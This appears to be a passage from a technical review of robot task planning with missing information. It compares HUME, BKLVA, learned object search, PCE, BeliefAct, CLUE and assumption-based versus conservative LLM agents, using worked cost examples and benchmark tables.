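In the worst case, planning over a probability distribution takes too much computing, which is a common objection to it. Lauri and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but they also describe sampling planners used in driving, grasping and searching for moving targets. These planners work poorly when there are too many actions to try. Shani reports that attempts to use POMCP on problems like the maze, which has 308 actions, succeeded only on tiny cases. Tru-POMDP avoids this problem by leaving out every action on objects that appear in none of the guesses, which works as long as the guesses include the right objects.

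The other objection is that the planner needs a source for its probabilities, and if they are wrong, it can be confidently wrong. Suppose the agent in the one-round tiger game believes that its hearing is 85% accurate when it is really 70% accurate. It still opens a door at a lead of three, expecting to gain 5.2, but it loses 4.4 on average. It has to listen longer to get that lead, and it picks the wrong door 7% of the time instead of 0.5%. At 70% accuracy, no lead makes the game profitable, so an agent with the right model would refuse to play if it could.

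Builders often have little data for these numbers. Koh and colleagues set the chance of removing a cover at 4/5 after three successes in three groups of trials, and the chance of a successful grasp at 6/7 after five in five. Defenders can reply that the other approaches also use probabilities, but unstated ones. Assuming that the mug is in A amounts to giving A a probability of 1, which is usually further from the truth than a rough estimate. A robot can also correct its estimates as it works. Lauri and colleagues describe an indoor navigation system that started with approximate models of its sensors and movements and adjusted them using what happened on its journeys.

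Language models remove only some of the work of building a model by hand. People still specified what Tru-POMDP's four kinds of action do and what each costs, and its actions always work as described. Tang and colleagues leave hidden properties of objects to future work, so their robot could search a kitchen for a can of drink but could not represent uncertainty about whether the can contained sugar.

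## The case for writing checks into a symbolic plan

An ordinary planning program needs no probabilities and can plan a long errand in well under a second, but it treats every statement in its problem file as a fact. One remedy is to label some statements as unverified and give the robot actions for verifying them. The program then works out when the robot can make each check, just as it works out when the robot can open a door.

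### Guesses that come with their own tests

Xiao and colleagues built HUME (Hypothesis-driven Uncertainty-aware Model Expansion) on this idea. It starts with a map of the rooms and furniture and a PDDL file of the robot's actions. A language model translates the instruction into a logical goal, for example that a mug with a smiley face is in the fridge. HUME compares the goal with the robot's current information and lists what is missing, in this case a mug and anything with a smiley face.

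The language model then proposes a hypothesis to fill each gap. A hypothesis contains a guess, any other guesses it depends on, and a verification condition, which is the situation the robot must be in to test the guess. For example, the robot must be at the counter to test whether there is a mug on it, and must be holding the mug to test whether it has a smiley face.

HUME writes these guesses into the problem file as an assuming planner would, but it labels every object that has an unverified guess attached. It also creates an action for verifying each guess. A simplified version looks like this:

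```
(:action verify-smiley
  :parameters (?robot ?mug)
  :precondition (and (verified-exists ?mug)
                     (holding ?robot ?mug)
                     (not (verified-smiley ?mug)))
  :effect (verified-smiley ?mug))
```

A real check can also refute the guess. Determinization would normally produce a second action for that outcome, but HUME omits it because a refuted guess can't help the robot reach the goal. The planner therefore treats every check as if it will succeed, and HUME handles failed checks when they happen.

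HUME penalizes actions that rely on unverified guesses, which favors plans that check them. According to the appendix by Xiao and colleagues, an ordinary action has a cost of 1, while an action on an object with an unverified guess has a cost of 10. Because the planner searches for a low-cost plan, it adds a check when that avoids enough penalties. HUME also has an option to make verifying every guess part of the goal.

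HUME treats a guess from the language model as true if the model gives no verification condition for it. One example in the model's prompt is that a toaster toasts the bread placed in it. Few people would check that, but under this rule the language model determines which of its own guesses go untested.

### A mug that turns out to be the wrong one

One of the tasks for HUME's real robot was to put a smiley-face mug in the fridge. There were mugs on the kitchen counter, the kitchen island and the coffee table, and only the one on the island had a smiley face. Suppose the language model guesses that the right mug is on the counter. The cheapest plan is then:

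```
go to fridge
open fridge
go to counter
verify that there is a mug
pick up mug                        (costs 10)
verify that it has a smiley face
go to fridge
put mug in fridge
```

If a check costs the same as an ordinary action, this plan costs 17. The robot incurs the penalty when it picks up the mug because it can't verify the face until it is holding the mug. Without the two checks, the plan would be two actions shorter, but putting the mug in the fridge would cost 10 instead of 1, raising the total to 24.

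At the counter, an object detector finds a mug, which confirms the first guess. The robot picks it up and photographs it from four sides, turning its wrist 90 degrees each time. A vision-language model finds no smiley face. HUME marks the second guess as false, stores the result and prompts the language model for new guesses. The prompt includes the stored results so that the model won't propose the same mug again.

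Suppose the model now guesses the island. The robot is still holding the plain mug, so the new plan is to go to the island, put the mug down, check for another, pick that one up, check its face and take it to the fridge, which is already open. In the trial Xiao and colleagues describe, the robot went to the island first and found the right mug immediately.

The same cycle works for guesses about what actions do. When the robot had to turn off the living room light, it pressed one of two switches, went to the living room, saw that the light was still on and tried the other switch. Another robot had to set a microwave to 40 seconds. It guessed that each press of a button would add 10 seconds, saw the display go up by 5, and used the corrected figure for the remaining presses.

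### Six planners compared

Xiao and colleagues compared six planners. An ordinary PDDL planner wrote the plans in three of them, and GPT-4.1 did in the other three. Each group had one version without guesses, one that treated GPT-4.1's guesses as facts, and one that could plan checks on the guesses.

The experiments had three settings. In the simulated block world, the robot had to arrange blocks and heat, clean or otherwise process some of them, using machines, half of which had no label. The household simulation had eight tasks in five houses, with three trials of each task per house. The real robot attempted each of five tasks three times. The table gives success rates, with path efficiency in brackets. For path efficiency, a success scores the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the path taken, and a failure scores zero.

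| Planner | Blocks | Simulated houses | Real home |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no guesses | 28% (0.22) | 31% (0.15) | 27% (0.14) |
| GPT-4.1, guesses as facts | 36% (0.27) | 49% (0.29) | 27% (0.14) |
| GPT-4.1, guesses with checks | 69% (0.53) | 57% (0.37) | 87% (0.60) |
| PDDL, no guesses | 0% (0.00) | 0% (0.00) | 0% (0.00) |
| PDDL, guesses as facts | 42% (0.42) | 65% (0.50) | 27% (0.27) |
| PDDL, guesses with checks | 87% (0.77) | 82% (0.58) | 93% (0.86) |

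The PDDL planner always fails without guesses, as expected. GPT-4.1 succeeded without them in more than a quarter of trials, although Xiao and colleagues write that planners without guesses "consistently fail".

Adding checks raised the PDDL planner's success rate by 45 percentage points on the blocks, 17 in the simulated houses and 66 in the real home, where successes rose from 4 to 14 out of 15 trials. All five tasks in the real home involved a lookalike, such as a fish burger when the instruction was to serve a chicken burger. In one failure without checks, the robot put a remote control in the cabinet that lacked the red button specified in the instruction. Checks would probably help less on tasks where any remote control would do.

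The checks added little to the length of successful runs. Dividing path efficiency by success rate gives the average efficiency of the successes alone. For the PDDL planner that treated guesses as facts, this average is about 1 on the blocks and in the real home, so the planner probably succeeded only when its first guesses were right. With checks, the average is 0.89 on the blocks and 0.92 in the home, even though these successes include runs that began with a wrong guess.

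With the same guesses and checks, the PDDL planner also did better than GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's plans often broke physical rules, such as by picking something up when the gripper was already full. GPT-4.1 took 7.6 seconds to produce or update the guesses, and the PDDL planner then took about 0.25 seconds per plan. GPT-4.1 took 7.0 seconds to write a plan directly, but it had to replan more often on long block tasks.

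HUME's failures in the real home typically came from mistaken checks. In one case, the robot picked up the fish burger and the vision-language model classified it as chicken. The robot's grip can also hide the label or button being checked. HUME treats the result of each check as final, so one misreading is enough for the robot to deliver the wrong burger. The success rates also exclude most mechanical failures, because Xiao and colleagues repeated failed movements until they worked and put dropped objects back by hand.

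### Known true, known false or unknown

HUME records each guess as true, false or unknown. *Seeing is Believing* (Zhao, McClinton and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three values in a system called BKLVA. For a fact such as "the cup is empty", BKLVA stores two statements, "known to be true" and "known to be false". If neither holds, the fact is unknown. GPT-4o fills these in by answering yes-or-no questions about camera images. Zhao and colleagues prompt the model to answer "no" to both questions if it isn't sure, which leaves the fact unknown.

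A goal can then require knowledge, such as knowing that a drawer is empty, so the planner has to include a look inside. HUME's penalty only makes a check more attractive. Unlike HUME, BKLVA applies full all-outcomes determinization to each look, which lets the planner choose either result. If the robot has to clear out a closed drawer, the planner picks the result in which the drawer is empty, because the job would then be done. If the robot finds a block inside, BKLVA adds the block to its list of objects and replans. Zhao and colleagues note that, under some assumptions, replanning this way after every action is equivalent to solving the problem with the uncertain outcomes left in.

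BKLVA was tested in a simulation made from real photographs, with ten runs per task, against planners that used GPT-4o without explicit unknowns. It cleared the drawer in 80% of runs, while the best of the other planners did so in 10%. In another task, which takes at least 14 steps, the robot had to find sealed boxes and weigh them to learn which were empty. BKLVA succeeded in 70% of runs, and the other planners never did.

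In a third task, everything the robot needed to know was already visible. BKLVA took the shortest path every time. A version in which GPT-4o planned from written descriptions of the images also succeeded every time, but its path efficiency was only 0.49 because it took unnecessary steps. On the drawer task, however, BKLVA's successful runs had an average efficiency of only 0.4. Zhao and colleagues also showed BKLVA sorting cups on a real robot, but reported no success rate.

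Giving each fact one of three values records less information than listing the possible states. If the mug is in cupboard A, B or C, the robot can mark all three locations as unknown, but those marks don't record that exactly one location is right. After the robot finds A and B empty, a list of states would place the mug in C, while the mark for C would still be "unknown". BKLVA also assumes that observations are correct, and it doesn't search for objects the robot hasn't seen. People wrote its looking actions by hand, whereas HUME generates them from the guesses.

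### A whole search as one action

HUME shows the planner every check. Arnob, Merlin and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Task Planning with Missing Objects using Learning-Informed Object Search*, do the opposite and hide a whole search inside one action, called "find". To find a mug and bring it to the table, the robot searches one place after another until the mug turns up, picks it up and carries it to the table. The action ends with the mug at the table wherever it was at the start, so the planner can treat the result as certain. Only the cost varies, and the planner uses its expected value:

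cost of find = going to the next place and searching it + P × (picking up the object and delivering it) + (1 − P) × cost of continuing the search,

where P is the probability that the object is in that place.

This lets an ordinary planner compare a search with other ways of doing the task. With the earlier costs and probabilities for the three cupboards, the best search order cost 11 on average. If a glass would do instead of a mug, and the robot knows where to get one at a cost of 8, the planner should choose the glass. A planner that assumed the mug was in the easiest cupboard would estimate the search cost at 3 and look for the mug. If the glass cost 15, the search would be the better choice, but a planner that added a large penalty to every search would still fetch the glass. Arnob and colleagues tested both of these cruder estimates, which they call optimistic and pessimistic.

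Their formula, as written, is approximate because it doesn't raise the probability for the remaining places when the robot finds one empty. For the three cupboards, it would give 11.75 instead of 11. The error matters less in a home with several mugs, where an empty cupboard reveals less about the others.

Arnob and colleagues trained a small neural network on 500 simulated homes to estimate the probabilities from the names of the object, the container and the room. Over 200 searches in new homes, using its estimates cut the average cost by 59.9% compared with always going to the nearest unsearched place. They then ran five kinds of task 100 times each. The table shows the average costs, and its first two columns use the better of the two cruder cost estimates.

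| Task | Nearest place first, cruder price | Learned search, cruder price | Learned search, expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver three objects | 131.9 | 108.6 | 94.6 |
| Make breakfast | 115.0 | 88.6 | 82.6 |
| Make coffee | 152.3 | 121.8 | 112.8 |
| Make breakfast and coffee | 228.4 | 208.0 | 207.2 |
| Fetch any one of three objects | 27.9 | 22.7 | 22.0 |

Most of the saving came from knowing where to look. Giving the planner the expected cost saved another 13% when the robot had to deliver three objects. It saved only 3% when any one of three objects would do, although Arnob and colleagues designed that task to test the benefit of an accurate cost estimate.

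On breakfast and coffee together, the full method ran out of planning time in 17% of trials, compared with 10% for one of the nearest-first versions. The averages count each failure as a cost of 450. If each had counted as more than about 750, the nearest-first version would have had the lower average cost.

The results were mixed on a real robot that had to deliver a water bottle and a phone, starting from four different layouts. In one layout, the full method took 174 seconds, while the two alternatives took 264 and 311. In another, it did about as well as the learned search with a pessimistic estimate. In the other two, one of which had the objects in unlikely places, it was slower than that alternative.

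The "find" action covers only uncertainty about location. The planner assumes that a dish will be clean when the robot finds it, and replans if it is dirty. HUME could treat the dish's cleanliness as another guess to check.

### Checking a fact that is 99% certain

The expected cost of a search depends on how likely the object is to be in each place, but HUME's penalty is the same whether a guess is 50% or 99% likely to be right. Under the earlier threshold rule, a robot should check when (1 − p)L > c. HUME in effect replaces (1 − p)L with a constant penalty of 9 for each action on an unverified object.

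Suppose one action depends on a guess, a mistake would be as bad as 20 extra actions, and checking takes four. HUME plans the check because it adds 4 to the plan's total, while relying on the guess adds a penalty of 9. The check is worthwhile if the guess is less than 80% likely to be true. If the guess is 99% likely, the robot takes four extra actions to avoid an average loss of 0.2. Raising the penalty to 100 per action makes this worse, because the robot would then take a 50-action detour to confirm a guess it had almost no reason to doubt. If the goal requires every guess to be verified, HUME plans the checks however many actions they take.

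The constant can also be too small. If a guess is 90% likely to be right and a mistake carries a penalty of 500, the average loss from not checking is 50. HUME would still skip a check that took 12 extra actions, because 12 is more than 9. It also leaves distance out of its action costs, so a trip across the house counts the same as opening a door.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that HUME can't weigh degrees of confidence or risk. They designed it this way because language models don't yet provide reliable probabilities for their guesses, and because planning with such probabilities still takes too much computation on long tasks. They worry more about excessive optimism than about unnecessary checks. For example, a robot might go through an unfamiliar door to check a guess and then be unable to open the door from the other side. The planner can't foresee this because HUME leaves out the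 outcome in which the guess is wrong. Raising the penalty would only give the robot more reason to go through the door.

Their point about unreliable probabilities explains why HUME doesn't estimate p, but L and c are often easier to estimate. A builder could set a higher penalty for handling glass than plastic, and add a penalty for each metre travelled, without using a language model's confidence estimates. HUME already relies on the model's ranking of what is likely, because it uses only the top guesses. When Tang and colleagues limited their planner to the single most likely guess, it performed substantially worse.

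The probabilities don't have to come from a language model. Arnob and colleagues learned theirs from simulated homes, and Koh and colleagues used the results of earlier runs. The case for HUME's simpler scheme is strongest where no such data exists, as with an unlabelled light switch in a house the robot has never visited.

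## The case for letting the language model track and test its own hypotheses

HUME can guess what an unlabelled switch does because its designers allowed for three kinds of missing fact: objects, their properties and the effects of actions. Those categories don't cover a housemate who moves the mug while the robot is in another room, or a cat that is about to knock the dishes off a coffee table. Some researchers argue that nobody can list every relevant unknown in advance, so the language model should itself name the unknowns in ordinary language as they come up, choose how to test its guesses about them, and revise those guesses.

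### A planner and an evaluator

Sun and colleagues built an early system of this kind, LLM-POP, in 2023. It uses GPT-4 as both planner and evaluator. The planner chooses actions for a robot arm based on the task, the sensor readings and a record of what has happened so far. The evaluator uses the same record to write down which facts are still missing, what the sensor readings show about them, and whether any action failed.

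In one task, a robot arm had to stack the lighter of two equal-sized blocks on the heavier one. LLM-POP's planner had the arm lift each block and put it down, its evaluator worked out from the force readings which was heavier, and the planner then had the arm stack them. Across four tasks in which the robot didn't know the blocks' weights or which block was stuck to the table, LLM-POP succeeded in 33 of 40 simulated runs. Without the evaluator, it succeeded in only 23, partly because GPT-4 sometimes repeated measurements it had already made. GPT-3.5 could name the missing fact but failed all 40 runs.

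Most of the failures with GPT-4 came from misreading the evidence, such as comparing readings from the wrong axis of the force sensor. LLM-POP also assigned no probabilities to its hypotheses, so it could not calculate whether a check was worth the effort.

### Scoring the assumptions behind a plan

When a language model explains its choice of action, it often mentions a guess in passing, for example that the bathroom cabinet may hold something useful. PCE (Planner-Composer-Evaluator), a system by Seo and colleagues, makes such guesses explicit for agents that share housework. One call to the model proposes an action and gives reasons. A second call arranges the guesses in those reasons, adding new ones where needed, into a tree up to three guesses deep that branches on whether each guess is true. Every path ends in one action, which can be a message to a partner. In an example from the prompt,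 an agent needs a fork, and the tree pairs three guesses with actions: the bathroom cabinet contains one (check the cabinet), the agent's partner, Bob, already took it (ask Bob), and forks are in the kitchen (go there).

A third call estimates three numbers for each path, and PCE combines them into a score:

score = likelihood × gain − λ × cost

The likelihood is the chance that the path's assumptions are all correct. The gain is how much the action would advance the goal in that case. The cost reflects the distance to travel or the length of the message, and λ is its weight. The agent takes the action on the highest-scoring path.

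Suppose the mug is either in cupboard A, next to the robot, or in cupboard B, in the next room. With λ = 1 and a gain of 1 for finding the mug, the scores might be:

| Assumption | Action | Likelihood | Gain | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug is in A | Open A | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Mug is in B | Go to B and open it | 0.6 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

PCE sends the robot to B, but the robot should open A first. If A is empty, the mug must be in B, and fetching it from there is worth 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Opening A first is therefore worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.75. Going to B first is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.71, even with no extra penalty for walking back to A.

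The error arises because Seo and colleagues set the gain to zero whenever a path's assumptions are false, which omits the benefit of ruling a place out. This matters most for pure checks, which under the earlier threshold rule help only when the assumption is false. The language model may partly compensate by giving a high gain to an action that mainly provides information, but the formula doesn't require it to.

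PCE also scores each path separately, even when several paths end in the same action. Suppose two paths, each with a likelihood of 0.3, end in going to the kitchen, and a third, with a likelihood of 0.4, ends in going to the bedroom. If the gains and costs are equal, PCE chooses the bedroom, although the kitchen is the right choice 60% of the time.

Seo and colleagues tested PCE on two simulated household benchmarks with two agents. In C-WAH, the agents find three to five objects and put them in one place, and in TDW-MAT they transport ten objects. The table compares PCE with the best of four other methods, which generally rely more on messages between the agents.

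| Model | C-WAH steps, PCE | C-WAH steps, best other | TDW-MAT objects delivered, PCE | TDW-MAT objects delivered, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 42.8 | 46.8 | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-OSS:20B | 49.6 | 53.9 | 81.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemma3:4B | 59.2 | 62.6 | 70.8% | 67.5% |

PCE took 5% to 9% fewer steps and delivered 3 to 8 percentage points more of the objects. With GPT-4o mini on C-WAH, it sent an average of 1.7 messages per task, while the other methods sent at least six. Sending too many messages can be worse than sending none. When twelve people took turns as the agent's partner, PCE needed 72 steps, a version that never sent messages needed 76, and a version that sent one before every physical action needed 114.

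It is less clear how much the tree and the scores contribute. With GPT-4o mini on C-WAH, PCE's first call alone took 46.7 steps, about four more than the full system, and used 40% fewer tokens. Adding only the tree or only the scores to that call didn't help. The full system normally kept the last three messages, and keeping two or four instead raised its average to about 50 steps, a larger increase than removing both the tree and the scores caused.

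### Questions, answers and expected observations

PCE builds a new tree each time it plans, so it doesn't keep its earlier expectations to compare with what happened. BeliefAct, which Li, Weng and colleagues (2026) present in *Grounded in Imagination*, keeps a list of questions throughout the task. The language model writes the questions, which can be about anything that affects the task, such as which storage spot loses items when nobody is watching. Each question has competing answers, and each answer has a probability, a test action and a description of what the robot should observe if that answer is right.

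For the question "Where is the mug?", the list might start like this:

| Answer | Probability | Test | Expected observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cupboard A | 0.45 | Open A | A mug in A |
| Cupboard B | 0.27 | Open B | A mug in B |
| Cupboard C | 0.18 | Open C | A mug in C |
| Somewhere else | 0.10 | Look around the next room | A mug in that room |

The robot opens A and finds it empty. On the next call, the model compares this with the expected observation and marks the first answer as refuted. It can also change the other probabilities, which the software then rescales to sum to 1. If the model leaves them alone, B rises to 0.49, C to 0.33 and "somewhere else" to 0.18, as Bayes' rule requires. In the same call, the model chooses the next action, such as opening B. If all three cupboards are empty, only "somewhere else" is left, and the model can replace it with more specific answers, such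 as the dishwasher.

The robot may learn the answer to one question while investigating another. In one test, it was searching a garden for a chocolate bar when it saw a waffle it had earlier put on the breakfast table. Until then, the model had believed that a visitor was leaving the food alone. It then concluded that the visitor was carrying food to a table in the garden, and used this to decide where to look for the remaining items.

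*Agent-BRACE* (2026) instead records beliefs as separate statements with labels such as "almost certain" or "doubtful", and requires entries on fixed topics such as the agent's location. *LAMB* (2026) argues against written lists in general, because each hypothesis must repeat evidence it shares with the others. When space is short, the agent either forgets findings or commits to one hypothesis too early.

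### Where BeliefAct saves time

Li and colleagues tested BeliefAct with Gemini 3.8 Flash on DUET-Bench, their own set of 240 simulated household episodes. In 60 episodes, the robot searched for objects. In another 60, it had to work out an unstated rule, such as which foods belonged to the intended meal. In the remaining 120, someone or something other than the robot moved objects during the task.

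They compared it with four other methods. In "direct choice", Gemini picks each action based on its observations and notes. "Location probabilities" adds a list of how likely an object is to be in each place. The other two were PCE and a version of HUME in which Gemini wrote the PDDL model itself, because the benchmark doesn't supply one. Each round is one action, and a failed episode counts as 200 rounds. The interaction cost is the distance travelled plus penalties for actions such as grasping.

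| Method | Success | Average rounds | Interaction cost | Finished within 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefAct | 86.7% | 61.4 | 169.7 m | 75.0% |
| HUME | 84.6% | 65.3 | 181.3 m | 67.1% |
| Direct choice | 84.6% | 66.5 | 174.0 m | 67.5% |
| Location probabilities | 85.4% | 67.5 | 177.2 m | 67.1% |
| PCE | 82.5% | 71.7 | 183.8 m | 65.0% |

BeliefAct did best on all four measures, but some of its leads were small. It succeeded in 208 episodes, only three more than the runner-up. It took 6% fewer rounds than HUME and 14% fewer than PCE, and its interaction cost was 2% to 8% lower than the others'. The clearest gain was under the 60-round limit, where its completion rate was 7.5 to 10 percentage points higher. The 95% confidence interval excludes zero for each of these four comparisons.

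On object search, where the robot only had to find things, BeliefAct averaged more rounds (78.4) than HUME (74.0) or direct choice (77.1). It also had the highest interaction cost, though it succeeded slightly more often than the others.

The savings were larger when objects moved during the task. On those episodes, BeliefAct averaged 44.1 rounds, and the other methods averaged 48.6 to 56.1. Li and colleagues took 54 episodes that all five methods had solved and split each one at the moment the robot first saw that something had changed. Before that moment, every method took 11 to 13 rounds, and the differences were too small to be reliable. Afterwards, BeliefAct took 19.8 rounds, compared with 24.7 for direct choice, 29.7 for location probabilities and 32.2 for PCE. HUME took 21.7, which is too close to BeliefAct's figure to show a reliable difference.

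HUME's higher average on the changing episodes came mostly from one task, in which objects disappeared from one of three storage spots while the robot wasn't looking. HUME declared the job finished too early in 14 of 30 episodes, and BeliefAct did so in 10. In all 30, HUME's planning model left out the possibility that a stored object could disappear.

The model's freedom to write its own questions made the most difference. When Li and colleagues replaced these questions with fixed ones for each task, the average number of rounds on changing episodes rose from 44.1 to 52.7. It rose to 50.4 when the model rebuilt its list every round, and to 49.0 without the expected observations. The benefit of competing answers is harder to judge because, without probabilities, keeping several ranked answers took an average of 49.8 rounds, while keeping a single answer took 46.6.

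BeliefAct's advantage over direct choice disappeared with a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Terra. BeliefAct succeeded in 211 episodes and averaged 56.1 rounds, while direct choice succeeded in 209 and averaged 55.5. Direct choice also lets the model keep notes between rounds, so Terra may be able to track its hypotheses without a special format.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) found a similar difference between models. Murphy's agents searched the web and estimated the probability of future events. Keeping a structured summary of the evidence with a running probability improved the forecasts of Gemini-3.1-Pro and Gemini-3-Flash, but not those of GPT-5.4.

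PCE's lead also depended on the language model. When Li and colleagues ran C-WAH with Gemini 3.8 Flash, PCE took 41.7 steps, more than direct choice (39.8) or BeliefAct (39.2).

### Working out what the task means

Sometimes the robot also has to work out what counts as success. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding "the barrel with the hazardous content". At the start, the robot knows neither where the barrels are nor what would mark one as hazardous.

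The CLUE system builds a searchable map as the robot moves around. In the example, GPT-5.1 searches the map for barrels and gets three candidates. One turns out not to be a barrel, and tarps cover the other two. The robot pulls off the tarps and reads the signs underneath, which show that one barrel contains water and the other dangerous chemicals. If a search for "red backpack" finds nothing, the model can try "backpack" and then "bag". It keeps a written record, without probabilities, of what it has confirmed, what it suspects, what it has ruled out and what is still uncertain.

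Ravichandran and colleagues gave a four-legged robot 15 real tasks, each attempted once. The robot completed 13 with CLUE, 14 with step-by-step instructions, and 3 with a planner that relied on its first search of the map. CLUE used almost twice as many actions as that planner. Because the planner could not revise its plan after a false match, the comparison supports checking and replanning in general but shows little about the value of the written record.

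On nine of the tasks, Ravichandran and colleagues also compared CLUE with DAAAM, a system that describes everything the robot sees before receiving a task. This comparison bears more directly on whether anyone can list the relevant facts in advance. CLUE solved seven of the nine tasks, and DAAAM solved two. DAAAM failed partly because it had no way to move a tarp, but also because its descriptions were often too general to distinguish similar objects.

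### Probabilities that need not obey Bayes' rule

BeliefAct's software rescales the probabilities, but the language model decides what each observation means, and it can get this wrong. In the storage task, objects disappeared only when they were out of sight. Watching them stay in place therefore gave no evidence about which spot was unsafe, and Bayes' rule would leave the probabilities unchanged. Yet in five of BeliefAct's ten failures on this task, Gemini 3.8 Flash lowered the probability of the unsafe spot after watching objects stay there. The model could also ignore its own uncertainty, and in nine of the ten failures it declared the task finished when no spot had a probability above 0.5.

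Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, argue that language-model agents accumulate a text history instead of maintaining probabilities. Two histories that justify the same belief can lead the model to different actions because the wording or the order of events differs. In their system, a separate program applies Bayes' rule to a fixed list of states and gives the model the resulting probabilities instead of the history. They report better rewards and more consistent decisions on the tiger problem and on a simulated attack on a computer network. As with any hand-built POMDP, someone has to write the program's model, which is easy for a problem with two doors and a tiger but not for a household with a visitor.

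In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) measured how far language models depart from Bayes' rule. They gave each model a piece of evidence, such as a remark about a person's taste in books, and recorded how much its odds between two possible answers changed. They then compared this with the change implied by the model's own probabilities for the evidence. Larger models were more consistent, but every model changed its odds too little. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 came closest, at about half the correct change on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, evidence that should raise a probability from 50% to 90% would raise it only to about 75%. These were small models without chat training, so current agents may behave differently.

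One reply is that Bayes' rule gives poor results if its inputs are poor. Murphy also tried updating forecasts with the rule, using Gemini-3-Flash to rate how well each search result fitted each possible outcome. On 80 questions, the best version scored 65.7, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Forecasts scored 70.4 when the language model instead wrote a new probability after each search.

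The other reply is that Bayes' rule can never raise the probability of a state that nobody listed, such as "a visitor is moving the food". *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010) describes the same gap in standard decision models, using the example of someone who buys insurance while unaware of some of the things that could go wrong.

Formal models can also gain new variables. The agent in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) adds variables that it learns about from an expert's advice. That requires an expert, whereas a language model can use general knowledge to suggest new variables, such as a visitor or a cat. Tru-POMDP's language model can suggest new states too, but only of the kinds its designers allowed for.

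A language model's own list of hypotheses can also leave out the correct one. In one episode, the robot had to divide eight foods between two countertops by an unstated rule. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a probability of 0.95 to the wrong rule and sorted all the food by it. When the episode didn't end, the model opened a new question, proposed the right rule and swapped two items. The other four methods all ran out of rounds on this episode. In other episodes, BeliefAct never proposed the right rule. When the foods had to be sorted by origin, it succeeded in only two of five episodes.

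## Whether early commitment costs more than it saves

In October 2026, Huang and colleagues measured what language-model agents gain and lose by planning on assumptions. They call agents that assume the missing facts aggressive and agents that plan only on observed facts conservative. They tested a version of each in which a language model wrote the actions directly, and another in which it wrote a PDDL problem for a planning program to solve. Three of the four methods follow ReAct, Plan-and-Act and PDDLego+, and the fourth, the aggressive agent that writes PDDL, was new.

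The navigation task has 100 problems, each with nine rooms. The agent knows which room it is in and which room holds a coin, but it doesn't know how the rooms connect until it explores. A conservative agent steps into an unexplored room and plans again from there, while an aggressive agent guesses the missing connections and plans a complete route to the coin.

In some runs, the aggressive agents also received ten statistics about the floor plans as priors. For example, room 1 was directly north of room 9 in 84% of the plans, and room 2 was directly east of room 1 in 86%. An agent in room 9 that had to reach room 2 could therefore guess north, then east. Huang and colleagues calculated these statistics from the test problems, so the priors were exact.

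The 100 household problems each had five rooms, 15 movable objects and 15 places to put them. The agent had to carry one object to a place in another room, such as slippers to the hall cabinet, without knowing where either was or how the rooms connected. It received no statistics, but the objects were in realistic places, so common sense could help.

The models were Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, though Gemini tried only ten of the household problems. An attempt ends when the agent succeeds or fails, and failure usually means the simulator rejected an action. A conservative agent that explores four rooms without a rejection may use four model calls but only one attempt. An aggressive agent whose third route works uses three calls and fails twice. The call count also includes calls to correct faulty PDDL.

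### Fewer calls, more failed attempts

The table shows the averages per navigation problem, with model calls first and failed attempts second.

| Model and output | Conservative | Aggressive, no priors | Aggressive, with priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash, actions | 4.23 / 0.03 | 4.09 / 3.10 | 2.47 / 1.47 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, actions | 4.43 / 0.09 | 3.68 / 2.69 | 2.51 / 1.51 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, actions | 4.45 / 0.00 | 3.61 / 2.61 | 2.62 / 1.62 |
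| DeepSeek-Flash, PDDL | 5.84 / 1.59 | 4.20 / 3.11 | 3.10 / 2.03 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, PDDL | 4.91 / 0.29 | 3.90 / 2.89 | 3.11 / 2.11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, PDDL | 4.68 / 0.32 | 4.46 / 2.88 | 3.59 / 2.10 |

Commitment made little difference to how many problems the agents solved. Agents that wrote actions solved 99% or 100%. Agents that wrote PDDL solved at least 97% with DeepSeek and Gemini, and 73% to 76% with Qwen, which often failed to produce usable PDDL.

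Without priors, aggressive agents that wrote actions made 3% to 19% fewer calls than conservative agents and failed about three times per problem. With priors, they made 41% to 43% fewer calls and failed about 1.5 times per problem. The reduction varied more for agents that wrote PDDL, from 23% with Qwen to 47% with DeepSeek.

On the household problems, aggressive agents that wrote actions also saved calls, but the PDDL results broke the pattern:

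| Model and output | Conservative: solved, calls / failures | Aggressive: solved, calls / failures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash, actions | 100%, 5.69 / 1.33 | 98%, 3.81 / 2.83 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, actions | 100%, 5.89 / 0.14 | 100%, 3.67 / 2.67 |
| DeepSeek-Flash, PDDL | 63%, 24.41 / 11.58 | 75%, 12.34 / 10.65 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, PDDL | 30%, 18.26 / 5.29 | 26%, 6.20 / 3.07 |

With both models, the conservative PDDL writer failed more often than the aggressive one and used two to three times as many calls. When writing actions on Gemini's ten problems, however, the conservative agent failed less often than the aggressive one and used slightly fewer calls (4.7 against 5.0).

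Part of the trouble with PDDL is that the model has to update the agent's location in the problem file after each move, and DeepSeek often left it as the starting room. This error caused 96% of the conservative PDDL writer's failed attempts on the navigation problems. It occurred even when Huang and colleagues supplied the whole map, which left nothing to guess. With the map, the conservative PDDL writer solved only 69% of the problems, while the aggressive one solved all of them. Huang and colleagues did not sort the household failures by cause, so it is unclear whether outdated locations explain those too.

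Qwen's low failure counts on the household problems are also misleading. It could make up to 20 attempts per problem, but its aggressive PDDL writer averaged 3.3 and left 74% of the problems unsolved. Most runs on the unsolved problems must have ended early, probably because the model couldn't write PDDL that the planning program could solve.

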